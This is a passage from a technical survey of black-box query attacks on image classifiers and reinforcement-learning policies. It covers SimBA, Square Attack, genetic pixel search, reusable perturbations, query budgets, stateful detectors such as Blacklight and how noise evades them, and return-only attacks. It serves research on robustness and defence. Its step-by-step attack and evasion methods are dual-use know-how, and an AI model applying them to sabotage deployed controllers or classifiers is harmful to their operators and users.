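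On ImageNet, SimBA fooled a classifier on 98.6 per cent of images with an average of 1,665 queries. With low-frequency patterns, it took 1,283 queries and succeeded on 97.8 per cent. The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues took 28,174 queries and succeeded on 85.4 per cent. But SimBA's step of 0.2 is 51 grey levels, far more than the bounds on individual inputs in most attacks on policies.

With a small ε, the single-pixel version loses much of its advantage. If all 7,056 pixels of an Atari frame have equally steep slopes, reaching half the full effect takes 3,528 accepted steps, or about 5,300 queries. That is only a quarter fewer than central differences need for the same pixels.

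Guo and colleagues suggested policy networks as a future target. *SEBA* later included SimBA and Square Attack in its tests on simulated robots that observe images.

### Square Attack

Square Attack changes many pixels with each query. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful perturbations under a bound ε usually shift every input by the full amount, up or down. The attacker therefore only has to choose signs:

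1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε at random in each colour channel.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and resets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per colour channel.
3. The attacker queries the model and keeps the new square if the margin improves.
4. The attacker repeats this with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes.

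The first squares cover 5 per cent of the image, and with 10,000 queries available their area halves eight times. On an 84 by 84 Atari frame, this schedule would start with squares 19 pixels wide and end with single pixels.

Square perturbations suit attacks on convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small square filters across the image. A perturbation changes a filter's output most when it covers the filter's whole window. Among shapes of 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square covers the whole window of a 3 by 3 filter at 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle does so at 14, and a 2 by 18 strip at none.

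Experiments supported this reasoning. Against an ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.05, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares cut this to 153, and giving each colour channel in a square a single sign cut it to 73. Replacing the initial stripes with random noise raised the average from 73 to 91. The Bandits attack took 727 queries on the same classifier.

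Later squares can overwrite earlier ones, so the attacker can correct a bad choice. Andriushchenko and colleagues criticise SimBA because its steps are orthogonal and so cannot undo one another.

Square Attack needs slightly more of the policy's output than SimBA does, because it uses the scores of both the original action and the highest-scoring alternative. Atari policies also use convolutional filters, so the argument for squares should apply to them. It doesn't apply to a policy that observes a list of speeds and positions, because neighbouring entries may be unrelated.

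Square Attack does not try to make the perturbation smaller than the bound allows. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports that, on 100 images from each of three datasets, Square Attack succeeded every time, but a smoothing-based zeroth-order method found much smaller perturbations, with a lower success rate on ImageNet.

### Query attacks on image classifiers in 2026

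Square Attack is still a standard point of comparison, although newer methods beat it on some models. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, compared it with SimBA and their own method, RIBA. RIBA trains a small network during the attack to predict how well a perturbation will work, then uses those predictions to choose the next query. The median numbers of queries for successful attacks were:

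| Classifier and bound | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 116 | 67 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 1,021 | 31 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 690 | 102 | 79 |

Square Attack and RIBA each succeeded on at least 99 per cent of images. The last classifier is a vision transformer, which has no sliding filters, and Krone and colleagues suggest that the initial stripes work less well on it. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), attacks that use only the label still need thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks can need only dozens.

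Averaging methods such as NES sometimes outperform search methods. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, ran six attacks on the latent codes of an image generator instead of on pixels. With up to 720 queries per image, NES reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.6 per cent, compared with 24.1 per cent for Square Attack and 70.8 per cent for SimBA. SimBA changes one number at a time, so it can't alter much of the code in so few queries. Square Attack changes squares of latent numbers, which don't match the classifier's filters because the classifier receives only the finished image.

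Against a classifier trained to resist attacks, RIBA succeeded on only 18 of 100 images, with 10,000 queries per image. A gradient attack with 10,000 steps did no better.

Javeri and colleagues instead alter the probabilities in each reply while keeping the top label the same. The altered scores make an attacker keep changes that hurt the attack and discard ones that help it. If the gradient of the altered loss is at an angle θ to the true gradient, the attacker misjudges a very small random step with probability θ/180°, which is 25 per cent at 45 degrees. With a limit of 1,000 queries per image, the defence cut Square Attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 99.4 to 30.7 per cent. Adding random noise to the classifier's outputs cut it only to 64.1 per cent, but cut the success of Bandits, which estimates gradients, from 98.0 to 47.7 per cent.

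### A genetic search for single pixels

In work released in 2019 and published in 2020, Qu and colleagues used evolutionary search to attack policies that played Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider. For each game, they took four policies from a public collection, one trained with each of DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR. A2C and ACKTR train a policy alongside an estimate of each state's value. All the policies had the same network design and were trained for 40 million time steps. The attacker received action probabilities, and the policies always took the most probable action.

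The attacker describes each altered pixel by three whole numbers: its column, its row and the change in its brightness. The change can be any size that keeps the brightness between 0 and 255. For one pixel there are 84 × 84 × 256 possibilities, about 1.8 million, and the attacker may test at most 400 of them per frame. For two pixels there are about 1.6 trillion possibilities.

A genetic algorithm searches these possibilities for a positive margin:

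1. It draws ten candidates at random and queries the policy with each.
2. It keeps the two with the highest margins.
3. It makes four new candidates by crossover, which joins the start of one list of numbers to the end of another. For example, crossing (30, 50, 200) with (62, 11, 90) can give (30, 11, 90).
4. It makes four more by mutation, which adds small random numbers to an existing candidate.
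5. It repeats the selection, crossover and mutation until a candidate has a positive margin or the 400 queries run out.

The published description sets the standard deviation of the mutations at 0.1. Rounding to whole-number coordinates would cancel nearly all of these mutations, so mutation can help only if the code rescales the coordinates first.

Qu and colleagues varied the number of altered pixels from one to ten and ran each attack 30 times. In most games, altering four pixels or fewer was enough to make the policies fail almost completely. Altering one pixel cut the returns in Breakout by more than half, and altering two reduced the DQN agent's score in Qbert to 0. In Space Invaders, the A2C policy scored higher than the DQN policy without an attack, but its return fell faster as the number of altered pixels grew, so a higher score without an attack did not mean greater resistance.

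### Choosing frames and reusing pixels

The attacker perturbs only frames on which the policy seems confident, meaning that the scaled entropy is below a threshold. For *m* actions with probabilities *p*<sub>a</sub>, this entropy is

$$\zeta = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{a} p_a \log p_a$$

Four actions with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a ζ of about 0.12. In the tests that varied the number of pixels, the threshold was the average entropy over all frames.

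When the attacker perturbed four pixels per frame, raising the threshold generally lowered the return, because the attacker could perturb more frames. In Breakout, the PPO, A2C and ACKTR policies scored 0 once the threshold passed 0.3. In Qbert, all four policies scored below 2,000 once the threshold passed 0.6, including a PPO policy that normally scored 14,000.

The attack that needed the fewest changes cut the DQN agent's return in Breakout from 224 to 13.7 by altering one pixel in each of about six frames out of 535. The 535 is an average, and the paper does not specify whether it comes from attacked or normal episodes, which matters because successful attacks shorten the game. The PPO policy also lost much of its return after attacks on 27 frames.

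Successive frames look alike, so a pixel change that worked on one may work on the next. Qu and colleagues tested this with a warm start, which places the best perturbation from the previous attacked frame among the first ten candidates. They compared it with a fully random start on four frames from each game, running each search ten times. Searches with the warm start generally found a positive margin much sooner, and on some frames those with the random start did not find one. Sometimes the previous perturbation worked without further search.

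Twenty-four frames are not enough to establish Qu and colleagues' conclusion that attackers could operate in real time with little or no computation. Also, when the attacker perturbs only a few frames, the previous attacked frame may be from much earlier in the game, and the objects on the screen will have moved since then.

### How much the single-pixel results prove

These perturbations are sparse but large at the pixels they change. A pixel that goes from black to white changes by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a thousand times the bound of 0.001 that Huang and colleagues found sufficient in many cases. But a perturbation at that bound could total 28 over all 28,224 inputs, compared with 1 for the single pixel. Which attack is smaller depends on what the defender can detect. A human might miss either one, but a filter that replaces isolated bright or dark pixels with the average of their neighbours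 could remove the single-pixel change.

The result can also seem more surprising than it is because so little of the frame changes. When Breakout's screen is shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, the ball covers only a pixel or two, so changing one pixel can erase much of the ball or add something that resembles a second one. The player also has only five lives and loses one with each missed ball, so six attacked frames amount to roughly one per life.

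The experiments also do not show how much the genetic algorithm contributes, because Qu and colleagues did not compare it with choosing pixels at random. If 1 in 100 single-pixel changes switches the action, 400 random guesses have a 98 per cent chance of finding one that does. If only 1 in 1,000 does, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and a better search method could improve on random guessing much more.

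Qu and colleagues also assume that attacking low-entropy frames is especially harmful. Their example from Pong makes this plausible, but they did not attack an equal number of random frames for comparison. Raising the entropy threshold changes both which frames the attacker perturbs and how many, so the results don't isolate the effect of choosing low-entropy frames.

A policy's confidence can also fail to reflect how much its choice of action matters. For example, a PPO policy may almost always choose "stay still" while the ball is far away, even though any action would do. It may be undecided between left and right when either would avoid a collision but staying still would be fatal. An attacker who used entropy to choose which frame to attack would then choose the wrong one.

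For DQN, the added softmax computes the action probabilities from Q-values, so the entropy is low only when the actions' estimated returns differ widely. Low entropy is therefore a more direct sign in DQN that the choice of action matters, which may help explain why six frames were enough in Breakout.

The softmax also makes DQN's entropy depend on the scale of the rewards. Two actions with Q-values of 1.0 and 1.1 have a scaled entropy of 0.998. Multiplying every reward by 100 gives Q-values of 100 and 110 and an entropy of 0.0007, although the policy still chooses the same action. The same threshold therefore selects different kinds of frames for DQN and PPO. In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN agents' returns stayed fairly stable until the threshold was close to 1, which Qu and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of frames attacked. The difference between 6 frames for DQN and 27 for PPO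 in Breakout does not show that DQN policies are easier to fool.

Finally, Qu and colleagues attacked only policies trained in the ordinary way. They tested none of the methods, surveyed by Schott and colleagues, that train policies under attack to make them more resistant. Such training might not stop this attack, however, because a policy that has learned to tolerate tiny changes to every pixel has not necessarily learned to ignore one pixel that turns from black to white.

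## Counting queries over a whole episode

The total number of queries is not enough to tell whether an attack is practical, because papers often merge three different quantities. The first is the number of victim queries, which are inputs that the victim policy processes. The second is the number of environment steps, which are actions that the game, simulator or robot carries out. The third is the time the attacker has, between sensing and acting, to choose a perturbation for the current observation. A live query adds one victim query and one environment step, while a side query adds only a victim query.

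The repeated "environment queries" that *SEBA* describes as impractical, for example, are slow because the task has to run one step after another. The 14,112 queries that Xiao and colleagues count for one frame are side queries, which need no environment steps. With live queries, the same estimate would take 14,112 steps, or about fourteen episodes of 1,000 steps, and each measurement would come from a different moment.

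Time also depends on the number of sequential rounds. A round is a set of queries that the attacker can send together because none depends on the reply to another. Finite differences take one round, since the attacker knows every test input in advance. Square Attack tests one change at a time and chooses the next after reading the reply, so each query is a separate round.

### How many queries fit between two actions

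Suppose a controller acts 20 times a second and the policy takes 1 millisecond to reply. Each step lasts 50 milliseconds, which leaves time for 49 side queries, sent one after another, besides the query that chooses the real action. At 1 millisecond per query, the controller would act 282 times during a full estimate by finite differences, and about 25 times during adaptive sampling with 10 iterations. Forty-eight queries are enough for 24 random directions. For a single 84 by 84 frame, the resulting gradient estimate has a cosine of about 0.06 with the true gradient.

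If the attacker has a copy of the policy that processes 300 inputs together in one millisecond, the full estimate takes 48 milliseconds and just fits. Adaptive sampling takes about 10 milliseconds, one for each round. If the copy can process all 14,112 inputs together, the full estimate takes 1 millisecond and adaptive sampling still takes about 10, so the full estimate is faster despite using more queries. Square Attack can run 49 tests in every case. The genetic search of Qu and colleagues tests eight new candidates per generation, so its limit of 400 queries amounts to about 50 rounds, which is slightly too many.

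Batching does not help when replies are slow. If the policy runs on a remote server and a reply takes 60 milliseconds, one round of queries does not fit into the step.

A reply time of 1 millisecond is realistic for a small network. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) timed attacks on Atari agents whose games ran at 60 frames a second. Subtracting the agent's response time left 15.7 to 16.3 milliseconds per frame for the attack, which implies that the agent responded in about 0.4 to 1 millisecond. They concluded that finite-difference attacks cannot run in real time because they query the agent too many times.

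### The cost of a 1,000-step episode

An attacker can avoid most of the queries by computing one perturbation from a few early frames and adding it to every later frame. The table compares this with computing a new perturbation at every step, for a 1,000-step episode with frames of 84 by 84 pixels. The query counts are based on two queries per pixel position, the figure from *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The last column gives the returns Xiao and colleagues measured over 500 frames of the driving simulator TORCS with ε = 0.05. Without an attack, the policy's return was 571.4.

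| Method | Queries per episode | Sequential rounds | Time at 1 ms per query, one at a time | TORCS return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full estimate at every step | 14,112,000 | 1,000 | 3.9 hours | 11.9 |
| Adaptive sampling at every step, 10 iterations | 1,233,000 | about 10,000 | 21 minutes | 220.6 |
| Full estimate on 12 early frames, then reuse | 169,344 | 1 | 2.8 minutes | 30.3 |
| Adaptive sampling on 12 early frames, 10 iterations, then reuse | 14,796 | about 10 | 15 seconds | 492.2 |
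| Adaptive sampling on 12 early frames, 100 iterations, then reuse | 71,112 | about 100 | 71 seconds | 28.7 |

Adaptive sampling with 10 iterations uses the fewest queries but barely works. It measures about 9 per cent of the pixel positions in each frame, so over 12 frames the average position is measured only about once. The resulting pattern mostly reflects slopes from single frames, which may not persist. With 100 iterations, it measures each position in about five of the 12 frames, and the attack does as much harm as the full estimate with less than half the queries.

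At 20 steps a second, the episode lasts 50 seconds. An attacker who sends queries one at a time would finish the 100-iteration version after the episode had ended. This may not matter if the policy has no memory, because the attacker can record the frames, query the policy later and use the perturbation in another episode.

### One perturbation for all later frames

Xiao and colleagues call these online sequential attacks. The attacker leaves the first *k* frames unchanged, estimates the gradient of the loss at each of them and averages the results. With a loss that the attacker wants to lower, and *ĝ*<sub>i</sub> as the estimated gradient at frame *i*, the perturbation is

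$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\hat g_i\right)$$

If the loss is linear around every frame and the estimates are exact, no other fixed perturbation within the bound lowers the total loss over those *k* frames further. The total change in loss is δ multiplied by the sum of the gradients, and choosing each sign against that sum makes the total as low as possible. The loss can still rise in individual frames. If a pixel has a slope of 3 in one frame and −1 in another, the average is 1, so the attacker lowers the pixel, which reduces the loss in the first frame and increases it in the second. Averaging tends to cancel slopes that follow a moving object but keeps those tied to something that stays in place.

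The attack relies on later frames resembling the early ones. In TORCS, it worked well:

| Source of the fixed perturbation | Frames measured | Queries, full estimate | Return, ε = 0.05 | Return, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, from frame 10 | – | – | 581.7 | 583.6 |
| Random noise, from frame 60 | – | – | 604.2 | 603.4 |
| All of the first 10 frames | 10 | 141,120 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| All of the first 60 frames | 60 | 846,720 | 27.4 | 24.6 |
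| First 10, most varied Q-values | 2 | 28,224 | 400.8 | 386.6 |
| First 60, most varied Q-values | 12 | 169,344 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| First 10, least varied Q-values | 2 | 28,224 | 571.6 | 525.5 |
| First 60, least varied Q-values | 12 | 169,344 | 302.5 | 271.7 |

Using all of the first 10 frames did nearly as much harm as using the victim's true gradients, which gave a return of 8.6 at both bounds. With 60 frames, the policy drove undisturbed for 50 more frames, so the higher returns do not mean that the perturbation was weaker.

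The random noise in the table came from a uniform distribution, so most of its entries were presumably smaller than ε, while the attack changed nearly every input by the full ε. Randomly adding +ε or −ε to each input would have been a stricter comparison.

Results in other environments were mixed. The version with 12 frames and 100 iterations lowered the return in Pong from 6 to −9, compared with −13 for a new perturbation at every frame. In the driving game Enduro, it lowered the return from 43 to 27 with ε = 0.005 and to 11 with ε = 0.01, whereas a new perturbation at every frame lowered it to 2. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, it did not lower the return at the smaller bound (8,263.6, against 8,257.1 without an attack), but cut it to 1,498.4 at the larger one. The 500-frame label on the attacked HalfCheetah returns appears to be wrong, because the runner could hardly have earned 8,263.6,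 a full episode's return, in half the time.

The number of starting frames needed also varied by environment. In the 2019 version of *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 10 were enough for a strong attack on Pong, but 160 worked better than 10 or 60 on Enduro. Measuring a fifth of those 160 frames with full estimates takes 451,584 queries. Xiao and colleagues report that some choice of *k* worked reasonably well in each environment, but they found it by trying several. An attacker with a limited number of queries would have to guess *k* or use some of those queries to test different values.

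### Carrying a perturbation over to other episodes

Xiao and colleagues mark their sequential attacks as real-time, which is true of adding the finished perturbation but not of computing it. Tekgul and Marchal timed the version that uses the victim's own gradients. On Pong, computing the perturbation took 5.3 seconds for a DQN and about 7 seconds for PPO and A2C agents. An attacker who could not pause the game would have to let about 102 states pass on average before using the result. Adding a finished perturbation took 0.027 milliseconds.

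They therefore computed the perturbation once, from a recorded episode, and used it in later episodes. With ε = 0.01, it lowered a DQN's average score in Pong from 21 to −21, the worst possible, and in Freeway from 34 to 0.5. Recomputing the perturbation in every episode gave −20 and 2.0, so computing it in advance did not weaken the attack. The recomputed version also varied more in some games, because the first frames of an episode did not always represent the rest.

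These attacks used the victim's weights, and estimated gradients would be less accurate. But the attacks show that a query attacker does not have to finish within a single step, or even a single episode, if later episodes look alike. Atari games favour the attacker because their episodes are unusually similar. When Tekgul and Marchal applied the same averaging to an ImageNet classifier, whose inputs are unrelated photographs, the perturbation fooled it on at most 30 per cent of images. A method designed to find one perturbation for many different images had reached 78 per cent.

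Later work still uses fixed perturbations. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tests them on policies trained to imitate demonstrations. *CIVA* (2026) uses one as a baseline against agents that learn to predict their environment from images. That baseline is trained on recorded observations using gradients, which a query attacker would have to estimate.

### Choosing frames by their Q-values

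To save queries, Xiao and colleagues measured only the 20 per cent of starting frames whose Q-values varied most between actions. Finding these frames takes one query per starting frame to get its Q-values, which adds only 60 queries when *k* is 60. The variance formula averages over a finite list of actions, so it does not apply directly to robots with continuous actions, such as HalfCheetah.

The argument for the rule is that a wrong action costs more when the actions differ widely in value. Suppose an attack at time step *t* makes the policy take action *â*<sub>t</sub> instead of its usual action *a*<sub>t</sub>, and the policy then continues undisturbed. The loss in value at that step is

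$$G_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_t, \hat a_t)$$

Seen from the start of the episode, this loss is worth γ<sup>t</sup>*G*<sub>t</sub>. Attacking at an earlier step *m* therefore does more harm than attacking at a later step *n* when

$$G_m > \gamma^{\,n-m}\, G_n$$

Xiao and colleagues state as a corollary that the frame with the higher variance is always the more harmful one to attack. Their proof needs several further assumptions:

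1. The frame with the higher variance must also have the wider range of Q-values. With two actions this always holds. With four, Q-values of 10, 10, 0 and 0 have a variance of 33.3 and a range of 10, while 12, 6, 6 and 0 have a lower variance, 24, but a wider range, 12.
2. The attack must turn a wider range into a larger loss, for example by moving the policy from its best action to its worst. In the state with Q-values of 10, 10, 0 and 0, switching between the two best actions costs nothing. The attack does aim for the lowest-valued action, but a small perturbation may only bring about a different one.
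3. If the high-variance frame comes later, its loss must be large enough to outweigh the discount. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps between the frames, it must be at least 1.65 times as large. The proof assumes that the frames are close together or that the later loss is big enough, but the corollary includes no such condition. An attacker who cares only about the undiscounted score can ignore this one.

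The proof concerns which frame to perturb, but the sequential attack never perturbs the frames it selects. It uses them to compute a perturbation for later frames, so the gradients must carry over to those frames. Selecting a frame where an error would be very harmful does not guarantee that they will.

The selected frames may still be better sources for another reason. When the Q-values are nearly equal, the lowest-valued action is almost arbitrary and may change from frame to frame, so gradients aimed at different target actions partly cancel when averaged. When the values differ widely, the target is more likely to stay the same.

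In TORCS, when the attacker measured 12 of the first 60 frames, choosing those with the most varied Q-values left the policy with a return of 30.3, compared with 302.5 for those with the least varied. A more useful comparison would be with 12 frames picked at random, which Xiao and colleagues do not report. The closest substitute is their attack using all of the first 10 frames, which needed fewer queries than the 12 selected frames and left a lower return, 9.4. Part of the difference in return comes from starting the attack earlier. Still, the results give no reason to think that the selection rule saves queries compared with measuring the first few frames. Selecting two of the first 10 frames took fewer queries than measuring all 10, but left a return of 400.8.

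### What limits the number of queries

An attacker who uses live queries gets only one reply per step, so a 1,000-step episode provides at most 1,000 replies. Tekgul and Marchal assume that an attacker can neither reset the environment nor return to an earlier state, which rules out methods that replay the same step until they find a good perturbation. Side queries on a recorded observation avoid this limit, but a perturbation found after that step has passed is useful only for similar observations later on.

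Whether a number of queries is practical depends more on the form of access than on any fixed threshold. Xiao and colleagues give two examples of query access, an executable copy shipped to customers and an online service. With a copy, only computing power limits the attacker, and 14 million queries to a small network may be feasible. An online service can charge for queries or limit their rate.

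A controller's normal demand is also predictable, since one that acts 20 times a second needs 20 calls a second. If the service allowed 25, the attacker would have five spare calls a second, and the 71,112 queries for a reusable perturbation would take about four hours. At that rate, estimating the full gradient at every step of one 1,000-step episode would take almost 33 days.

Some attackers avoid the limit on queries by searching for perturbations without querying the victim. In Fan and colleagues' attack on robots, the attacker tests candidate perturbations on a substitute policy at each control step and sends the victim only the final one, so the victim processes no more inputs than in normal operation.

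### Detecting repeated queries

Search and gradient estimation both produce long runs of almost identical inputs, which a defender can look for. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this for image classifiers. "Stateful" means that the detector remembers earlier queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes how such a defence stores a compact description of each query and compares each new query with the stored descriptions. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the defender rejects the query or bans the account.

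*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison fast enough for large numbers of queries. The system rounds pixel values to a coarse scale, which removes tiny differences, and then cuts the image into overlapping strings of 20 or 50 values. It converts each string into a hash, a number that cannot easily be converted back, and keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. It flags a new image if more than 25 hashes in its fingerprint match those of an earlier image.

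In tests on four image classification tasks, Blacklight detected five query attacks in every run. It usually needed two to seven queries to do so, but 19 to 48 for Boundary Attack. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless test images triggered it. An attacker could send one query after each daily deletion of stored fingerprints, but even the fastest attack would then have taken about three years.

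These results depend on harmless queries differing from one another. In the ImageNet tests, consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs. But a policy's consecutive observations are nearly identical even without an attack. An Atari agent's stack of four frames shares three with the stack before it. If the system stores the frames one after another, about three quarters of the strings match, and so should about three quarters of the 50 hashes, well above the threshold of 25. With its default settings, Blacklight would therefore probably flag normal play at almost every step.

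Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested a similar case with classifiers. They gave Blacklight 100 harmless sequences of 50 successive camera stills. With default settings, it flagged all 100 when protecting a CIFAR-10 classifier and 96 when protecting an ImageNet one. After they tuned it to reduce false alarms, it flagged none of the harmless sequences but caught only 53 of 100 attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier and 41 of 100 on the ImageNet one. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) also warns that comparing queries one by one causes false alarms when harmless queries are similar.

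Lee and colleagues solve this by also checking the classifier's outputs. Their detector first collects at least 15 similar queries. It then uses a statistical test to check whether the probability of the original label is correlated over time, as it tends to be when an attacker builds each query on earlier replies. This version caught all 100 attacks on each classifier and flagged none of the harmless sequences.

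The solution may not carry over to policies, because their outputs are normally correlated over time. As a ball approaches the paddle, the probability of moving left may rise steadily over many frames. For Q-values, the correlation follows from their definition. If a step gives no reward and its outcome is certain, the Q-value of the best action equals γ times the best Q-value at the next step. With γ = 0.99, the two differ by 1 per cent. A test for correlation would probably flag an ordinary game.

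Attackers can also adapt by adding noise to each query and adjusting the noise until the detector no longer flags the queries as similar. When Lee and colleagues tested such attacks against Blacklight's default settings on ImageNet, Boundary Attack succeeded in 55 per cent of cases and HopSkipJump in 35 per cent. Neither attack succeeded on CIFAR-10.

No published work seems to have tested a detector of repeated queries on a reinforcement learning policy. The detectors that have been tested on policies look for perturbations during play. Tekgul and Marchal tested Visual Foresight, which predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions, then checks whether the policy responds to the predicted frame as it does to the real one. If the two responses disagree, it uses the action based on the prediction. With ε = 0.01, the defence fully restored a DQN's score in Pong when the attacker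 computed a new perturbation for each frame. Against a fixed perturbation carried over from another episode, the score stayed at −21, possibly because the earlier frames contained the same perturbation and so the prediction did too.

Tekgul and Marchal's detector learns how often each action follows another in normal play and checks for changes in that pattern. They report that it detects all then-known perturbations against policies. But it responds to the actions of a policy already under attack, so it would not reveal side queries made in advance to a copy of the policy.

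For an online service, counting queries may be more promising than comparing them. The defender knows that a controller should send one observation per time step, so even a few side queries per step would show up in the count, however closely they resembled normal frames. An attacker who used only live queries would pass this check, but would have to learn from one reply per step.

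## Episode return as the only feedback

An attacker who can't see the victim policy's actions may still find out how well an episode went. For example, a game may publish its final scores, and a delivery company's fuel records show how much fuel a vehicle used on each trip. In the return-only setting, the attacker chooses a rule for perturbing observations, applies it for a whole episode, and then learns only the return. Each time step queries the victim, but the attacker doesn't see the resulting action, so a 1,000-step episode uses 1,000 queries and yields one measurement.

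An attacker who sees the victim's outputs can judge each perturbation at the step where they apply it. An attacker who sees the reward at each step knows when the rewards fell but not which actions the policy chose. These settings can overlap, since many Atari games show the score on the screen and an attacker who can read the frames can usually work out the rewards. Return-only feedback is more realistic for an attacker who has installed a rule on a device such as a camera and receives no data back from it.

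### Dimension, noise and credit

The simulated runner HalfCheetah has 17 inputs and its episodes last 1,000 steps, so an attacker who chooses the perturbation to each input at each step separately has 17,000 numbers to set. Central differences need two episodes for each number, or 34,000 episodes for one estimate of the gradient, which takes about 20 days at 20 steps a second. The estimate is valid only near the perturbations where it was measured, so the attacker has to measure again after any large change to them.

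Noise makes each measurement less reliable. The return varies from one episode to the next even under the same rule, because the starting position, the environment and sometimes the policy are random. Suppose the return has a standard deviation of 100, and the attacker wants to detect a change that lowers it by 10. The attacker averages *n* episodes with the change and *n* without it. The difference between the averages has a standard error of 100√(2/*n*), which has to be 5 if a difference of 10 is to equal two standard errors. This takes 800 episodes on each side. For a standard deviation σ and a difference Δ, the number is

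$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Real policies can be much noisier than this. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the returns of PPO policies over 50 episodes. HalfCheetah's return had a mean of 7,117 and a standard deviation of 98, close to the figure in the example. Hopper, a one-legged jumper, had a mean of 3,167 and a standard deviation of 521, so detecting a difference of 10 would take about 21,700 episodes on each side of the comparison. The noise can also grow once an attack starts to work. Under an attack that maximises the change in the policy's actions, HalfCheetah's mean return fell to 1,836 and its standard deviation rose to 866, so detecting the same difference would take about 60,000 episodes on each side.

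These counts apply to the search for a harmful perturbation. Confirming that a finished attack works is far easier. Halving HalfCheetah's return, for example, lowers it by 36 standard deviations, which a single episode would reveal. Search methods that combine many rough estimates can also use fewer episodes per comparison. In the first example, with 100 episodes on each side, the measured difference has the right sign 76 per cent of the time, which is accurate enough for these methods.

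The remaining difficulty is credit assignment, working out which steps caused a change in the return. Suppose that at each of 1,000 steps the attacker picks one of two perturbations at random, and that the choice raises or lowers the return by 1. Even with no other noise, the other 999 choices give the return a standard deviation of about 32, which hides the effect of any single step. An attacker who compares average returns needs about 4,000 episodes for the effect of one step to reach two standard errors, though the same episodes can be used for every step. Solving for all the effects together would take about 1,000 episodes, one equation for each unknown. That works only if the effects are additive, but in a real episode an early perturbation changes the states in which all later ones act.

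The textured-sphere attack of Yang and colleagues did about half as much damage when its only feedback was whether the task had failed.

### Shared random seeds and simpler rules

An attacker with a simulator can reduce the noise by running both sides of a comparison with the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's random choices. Both episodes then begin in the same position and face the same random events, so their returns tend to rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the shared variation. If the correlation between the paired returns is ρ, the number of episodes on each side becomes

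$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\Delta^2}$$

If the returns of paired episodes have a correlation of 0.95, the attacker needs 40 episodes instead of 800. The correlation weakens when the paired episodes diverge, for example because the robot falls over in one and not in the other. The attacker also has to use a variety of seeds, since a perturbation tuned to one starting position may fail from others. Episodes on a physical robot can't be paired this way because there is no seed to reset.

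The attacker can reduce the number of unknowns by using a simpler rule. Adding the same perturbation at every step leaves only 17 unknowns for HalfCheetah. A linear rule has 306. It computes each perturbation from the current observation *s* as *As* + *b*, clipped to the bound ε, where *A* is a 17 × 17 matrix and *b* is a vector of 17 numbers. The table below shows how many episodes one coordinate-wise gradient estimate takes.

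| Perturbation rule | Unknowns | No noise | Noise, 800 episodes per side | Shared seeds, 40 episodes per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choice at every step | 17,000 | 34,000 | 27.2 million | 1.36 million |
| Linear in the observation | 306 | 612 | 489,600 | 24,480 |
| Same perturbation at every step | 17 | 34 | 27,200 | 1,360 |

At 20 steps a second, 27.2 million episodes take 43 years and 1,360 take 19 hours. The noisy columns assume that changing one unknown changes the return by 10. This assumption favors the separate rule, because shifting one input at one step out of 1,000 will usually change the return much less than shifting it throughout the episode.

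A simpler rule also excludes some attacks. For example, a constant perturbation can't leave the agent undisturbed at first and mislead it later, as the best attack in Qiaoben and colleagues' grid world does. But constant perturbations can still be very harmful, like those Tekgul and Marchal computed using the victim's weights.

### Evolution strategies applied to the return

Instead of testing the unknowns one at a time, the attacker can move them all at once in random directions. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to train policies from episode returns alone. They perturbed the weights of the policy being trained. An attacker can apply the same method to the list *w* of numbers that define the perturbation rule:

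1. The attacker draws *n* random lists *u*<sub>i</sub>, each as long as *w*, from a standard normal distribution.
2. The attacker runs one episode under each altered rule, *w* + *hu*<sub>i</sub>, and records its return *R*<sub>i</sub>.
3. The attacker estimates the gradient of the expected return and moves *w* a short way in the opposite direction, to lower the return.

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,u_i$$

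This is the NES estimator with the return as its loss. If the victim's actions are discrete, *h* has to be large enough to change some of them.

To reduce the noise in the estimates, Salimans and colleagues ran episodes in mirrored pairs, with *u* and −*u*, and replaced the returns with their ranks so that one exceptional episode couldn't dominate an update. They also shared random seeds between their computers, but for a different purpose from the paired comparisons above. Each computer could reconstruct the random lists the others had used, so they only had to send one another the returns. This reduces communication but not the noise in the returns.

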